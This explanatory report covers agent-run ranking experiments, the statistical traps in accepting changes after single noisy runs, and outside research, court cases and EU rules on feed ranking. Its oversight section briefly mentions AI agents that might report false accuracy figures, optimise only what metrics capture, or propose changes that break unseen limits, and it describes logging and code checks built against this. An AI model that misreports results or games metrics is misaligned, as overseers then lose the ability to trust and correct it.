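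It is unclear how much of this happened at NetEase. The program accepted about 4% of evaluations in one feed and 5% in the other, or roughly 70 changes. It had a feature that raised the threshold to allow for random variation between training runs, but NetEase had switched it off, so a single run could change the baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with a reference threshold of 0.001. The middle half of all measured effects spanned about 0.0012, but this spread reflects both noise and real differences between changes.

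In each round, Meta's agents trained about seven candidates and one extra model, apparently a repeat of the current one. To pass, a candidate's error had to be at least 0.0005 lower than the extra model's. Engineers based this margin on the average difference between such repeat runs. If that noise is normally distributed and the margin equals the average size of the difference, a change with no effect would still pass about 21% of the time. All the candidates in a round are compared with the same extra model, so if that model does badly by chance, they all look better.

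If each of the 325 accepted changes had really reduced the error by 0.0005, and the reductions had added up, the total reduction would have been at least 0.16. The final model's error was only 0.0224 lower than the original's. Luck may not explain the whole gap, because some accepted changes may not have ended up in the final model and some probably duplicated others' gains. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances only as decisions about where to search next.

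Experiments with language models that rewrite their own instructions show how large the problem can get. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models keep any rewrite that scored better on a small set of test questions, then checked the results on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In one set of runs that started from good instructions, the gains measured on 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. Ranking teams use far more data, so these figures don't carry over to them, but the gains they look for are also much smaller.

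### Keeping luck out of the baseline

Repeating the successful runs is the most direct remedy. In the example with 100 worthless changes, the 16 repeat runs would show an average gain of about zero, and only two or three changes would pass again. Meta's ads agent sometimes promoted a change after one run even though the results varied a lot. Gao and colleagues say a rule to repeat such runs automatically materially reduced this problem, but give no figures.

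A team can also raise the threshold. At 3 standard deviations, a worthless change passes about once in 740 tries, but a change with a true gain of 2 passes only 16% of the time. The best threshold depends on how good the agent's ideas usually are. If their true effects have mean μ and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², the expected true effect of a change is positive only if its measured gain exceeds:

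threshold = −μ × σ²/τ²

If ideas lower the score by 0.5 on average, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 1/0.25 = 2. If the average idea is neutral, the threshold is zero. The formula maximizes the expected gain from a single decision but doesn't account for its effect on later ones.

Stricter rules didn't improve results over whole runs in Hu and Tang's experiments. With 16 questions, a rule based on this kind of calculation ended 2.1 points below a rule that simply kept the best result, and one that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. This may be because a lucky baseline already makes it harder for later changes to pass, so a stricter threshold mostly rejects more good changes.

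Scoring a system on fresh data measures its progress more accurately, though it doesn't improve the system itself. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 unused questions, the average overstatement disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so a team needs more questions to detect small gains.

A live test of the final model, like Meta's, measures the total gain with real users. It doesn't show which of the accumulated changes helped, and some may have done harm. At NetEase, engineers choose what enters live tests, so keeping changes that scored well by luck mainly wastes computing time and misdirects the search. At YouTube, an agent uses live results to choose the next candidates, so the winning live results can also be partly luck. A fresh test of the winners would correct for this.

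Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system change its baseline only after measuring the noise and repeating the run. It can store promising candidates in the meantime. The researchers haven't yet tested these safeguards.

### What agents do to oversight

When an engineer designs a change, at least one person has thought about why it should work, but this may not be true when an agent designs it. Reviewing 100 experiments a week for half an hour each would take 50 hours. At Meta, an engineer reviewed the final combination of changes, several of which used techniques the team had never tried. As people understand less about each change, they depend more on the metrics to detect harm, and the agents have no reason to protect anything the metrics don't measure.

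Some relevant facts don't appear in any metric. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a system at Tencent in which an agent proposes a change to a recommender's settings and a person decides whether to make it. The developers kept this division because the agent's diagnoses were sometimes coherent but violated business limits it couldn't see. People also had unwritten reasons for their decisions, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze.

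Agents can also make the process easier to inspect. Meta's search system records the hypothesis, code version, training job, metrics and decision for every candidate, so engineers can rebuild the final model one change at a time. Reviewers of Meta's ads agent praised its clear records of failed ideas, which people often don't write up. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) uses append-only logs, so the system can add entries but not change old ones. Tencent's agent compared scores with settings and found that one item's weight in the live system was 67 times lower than the value shown in the configuration.

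Kuaishou requires its model-building agent to state in advance how a change should work and what signs of this should appear during training. In one case, adding a gate to the network raised a measure of accuracy by 0.0003. The system didn't record a success, because the training log showed that the gate had stayed almost closed and so couldn't have caused the gain. The agent then changed one line so that the gate could open, and accuracy rose by 0.0022. A team that looked only at the first accuracy gain might have kept a component that did nothing. The check covers only the mechanism the agent proposed, not everything the network learned.

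NetEase's records were incomplete. It kept structured guardrail results for only part of one feed and none for the other. It recorded which threshold applied for 480 evaluations in the first feed and none in the second. The records also don't reliably link offline candidates to the versions in the nine launch reviews, so an auditor couldn't trace a launch back to the run that produced it.

Code can enforce a rule more consistently than people in a meeting can. NetEase's program is designed to reject any candidate that breaches a guardrail, however high its score, with no exceptions available to the agents. Kuaishou's program reads accuracy figures directly from training logs because a language model might generate false ones. But code enforces only the rules that people write and keep enabled, as NetEase's unused noise setting shows.

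NetEase plans to extend its automation to live tests and launches. The rules in its code would then have to catch the problems that engineers now notice when choosing which candidates to test.

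## Outside experiments, courts and regulators

When a company tests a ranking change, it chooses what to measure. Outsiders can measure something else, such as whether people want the posts they see, but they need a way to vary the ranking, and the company can ignore their results. Courts and regulators can force a company to change its product or hand over its data, though they usually act long after a launch.

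### Twitter's control group and political reach

The users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 were a random 1% of accounts. Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter staff, later used this group to find out which politicians the ranking favoured. Their 2022 paper, *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, compared the share of accounts that a party's tweets reached in each group:

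amplification = reach with ranking / reach without ranking − 1

In Britain, ranking amplified Conservative politicians by 176% and Labour politicians by 112%. In Canada, the figures were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The researchers couldn't explain this difference. Interference may have distorted the figures, since tweets that did well in ranked feeds could reach the control group through retweets.

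Twitter could have made this comparison years earlier, because it already had the random groups. But its usual metrics measured users' activity, not whose tweets they saw.

### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 without the company's help. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's Twitter-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged both sets in random order, without having to remember which feed a tweet came from.

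The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

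Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, a clear success by that metric. But people only slightly preferred its tweets to those in the chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less.

Milli and colleagues tested ranking by what people say they want. They built each person a feed of the ten tweets that person valued most, out of roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostility fell sharply and people didn't see more of their own side.

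These results come from a small pool of tweets, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users, and they judged tweets once instead of using a different feed over time.

### Re-ranking feeds without the platform

A browser extension can also change what people see. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on X with 1,256 people for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025.

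The extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and hostility towards the other party. In one experiment, the system moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down the treatment group's feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts to the treatment group's feeds. Each experiment had its own control group. The extension delayed everyone's feed by about three seconds, so the delay couldn't explain a difference between groups.

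After a week of changed feeds, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. In-feed surveys also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these changes had faded by the survey after the experiment.

The cleaner feed did worse on the usual metrics. People spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, The Decoder reported. They also saw fewer posts but engaged with them at a slightly higher rate, according to ScienceBlog. A team would reject the change if it judged by total likes, but might launch it if it judged by likes per post.

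A longer experiment suggests that the trade-off differs between platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, one added news from credible sources, and others favoured political posts that might appeal to both parties or challenge stereotypes. The analysis covered 9,386 people.

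Averaged over the five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking may not have been the best available even for X's commercial aims. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so it couldn't measure changes in phone use.

The polarization result was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, and the researchers examined ten main outcomes, so the true effect could easily be smaller. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts challenging stereotypes. A company that added polarization to its metrics would still have to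 decide how much of a decline in user experience to accept.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a more favourable result on Bluesky, a smaller social network, where a feed that limited the influence of the most extreme users reduced the toxic content people saw. After the election, people with this feed enjoyed the platform more than people with an engagement-based feed did.

Browser experiments reach only people who agree to install an extension and, like a company's own tests, can't show how creators would respond to a full launch. Stray and colleagues expect that response would strengthen the effect. Other researchers need the platform's cooperation, but *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that companies increasingly restrict both collaboration and access to their programming interfaces. Milli and colleagues had used such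 an interface to collect the chronological tweets.

### Facebook's ranking changed during the 2020 study

Cooperating with a company also has risks. Meta and outside academics jointly ran the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, and Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization.

But Facebook changed the normal ranking during the experiment. Around the November election, it introduced emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, including giving more weight to the quality of news sources. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) found that the share of untrustworthy news in people's feeds fell by about a quarter after the changes.

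Random assignment still made the comparison fair, but the control group had an emergency version of the ranking for part of the study, so the results may not apply to Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month. If the emergency version also showed people calmer content, the study could have understated the political effects of the usual ranking.

Facebook's changes may not have had a lasting effect outside the platform. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* cites browsing data from 1.3 million American desktop users. Daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after Facebook gave news quality more weight, but the publishers' monthly traffic hardly changed.

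Another experiment gives reason to be careful with the finding of no political effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues. For example, they were more likely to prioritize Republican policy issues, according to the University of St. Gallen. People who switched the other way did not become less conservative.

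Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by whom people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. The Facebook study removed ranking for people who had used it for years, so it could have missed effects of this kind. A company's holdout can have the same problem if it removes a feature from existing users instead of withholding it from the start.

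### The 2026 verdict and settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube, and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Both companies appealed, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*.

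The states' case against Meta led to much larger payments. In October 2023 a group of states accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026, with four of the states. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that the settlement came in the trial's second week. The court entered the judgment on August 26, according to PPC Land. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

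News reports put Meta's total payment at either $17 billion or $18 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains the difference. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate settlement. Scientific American reports that Meta will pay roughly $12.7 billion of this over ten years, and another $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar protections and match that amount.

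The main terms set a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram for people under 18 and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also prompt them after 15 minutes of continuous use, silence notifications during school hours and offer a feed without personalized ranking, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) and Scientific American.

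These rules affect ranking decisions, even though they don't tell Meta how to rank, because they cap time spent for the heaviest users. The incentive to increase time spent remains for everyone else. Suppose a teenager would use Instagram for three hours a day without a limit, and a new ranking would raise that to three hours and ten minutes. Under a two-hour limit, the teenager's use stays at two hours and the new ranking shows no gain in time spent. But the team can still gain by raising another teenager's use from one hour to 70 minutes.

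A duty to measure harm before each launch would require Meta to make an outcome such as teenagers' sleep a guardrail metric in its A/B tests. The main terms don't include this duty. They provide for a foundation that will study teenagers' well-being, but its findings will come from outside the launch review.

The settlement creates an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to talk to the attorneys general. The auditor might ask for the results of tests on teenagers, but its main task is to check whether Meta complies with the agreement, and a ranking change that worsened sleep could comply with every term. The audit lasts five years, according to Fortune (2026), while Meta says most of the terms last ten.

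### What court cases make public

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. People outside Meta learned about its internal tests and discussions, including the figures on Take a Break, through discovery.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings that described a 2020 Meta project, code-named Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta had ended the work and buried evidence of harm, while Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers.

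Ortutay reports that jurors in the states' case saw an internal passage about regulation that included the sentence "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he didn't remember whether he had written it. George Volichenko, the former data scientist who testified about Take a Break, said he had been told that Instagram's well-being team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits.

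Lawyers pick the documents that help their side, so this evidence is a poor sample of a company's experiments. Meta also settled in the second week of a trial planned for about six, so the jury never heard the company's full answer or decided whether the documents proved the states' claims.

Meta argues that limits on one app send teenagers to another, so it wants TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. An experiment on Instagram alone would not measure that switch, so Meta might record less use even if teenagers spent just as long on their phones. Scientific American reports that some studies find higher well-being among moderate users than among young people who don't use social media at all.

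Discovery may also discourage companies from looking for harm. A company that tests whether a ranking change affects teenagers' sleep creates a document that a jury may see. If it never runs the test, it can say it had no evidence. A legal duty to assess risks reduces this advantage, because the company then has to explain why it has no evidence.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act creates such a duty for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must:

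- assess each year how their services, including their recommender systems, could harm minors, public health, elections and fundamental rights;
- make another assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks;
- take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, which may include testing and changing their recommenders;
- pay for a yearly independent audit;
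- offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

A company that breaks the law can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a company designs and tests its algorithms. Approved researchers can also apply for internal data to study these risks. The detailed rules for their access, which took effect in October 2025, mention A/B test results as an example of the data researchers can request. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

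If researchers obtain such results, they could use a company's existing experimental groups to study an outcome it hadn't considered, as Huszár and colleagues did at Twitter. They would still be limited to what the company recorded. For example, they could use ordinary logs to count how often teenagers opened an app at night, but they couldn't get survey answers about sleep if the company had never asked for them.

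In January 2025 the European Commission demanded internal documents from X on its recommender and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents on later changes through the end of the year. In January 2026 it extended its investigation to X's move to ranking based on Grok, the company's AI model. The Commission keeps evidence from such cases confidential, so the public can't tell whether it has received A/B test results.

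### Before the launch or after it

The Commission has acted on a product launch at least once. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over TikTok Lite, an app that had launched in France and Spain and rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission said TikTok had released the rewards programme without first assessing its risks. TikTok suspended the programme and that August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

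A rewards programme is easy to recognize as a major new feature, but most ranking changes are not. Many small launches could together raise minors' night-time use considerably without any one looking critical. The yearly assessment should detect their combined effect if the company kept a holdout, but by then all the changes will be in place.

The law lets each company choose its metrics and how large a loss it will accept. A company could meet its duty to reduce risks by making minors' night-time use a guardrail metric in every ranking test, and an auditor could check a sample of launch reviews to see whether reviewers respected the limit. The company could instead write a yearly report and leave its launch rules unchanged. The report might still lead to changes if a regulator challenged it, but it wouldn't stop a harmful launch in the meantime.

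In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommender broke the law. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission treats more frequent visits as a possible sign of harm, whereas launch reviews often count them as a gain, as Instagram's do with sessions.
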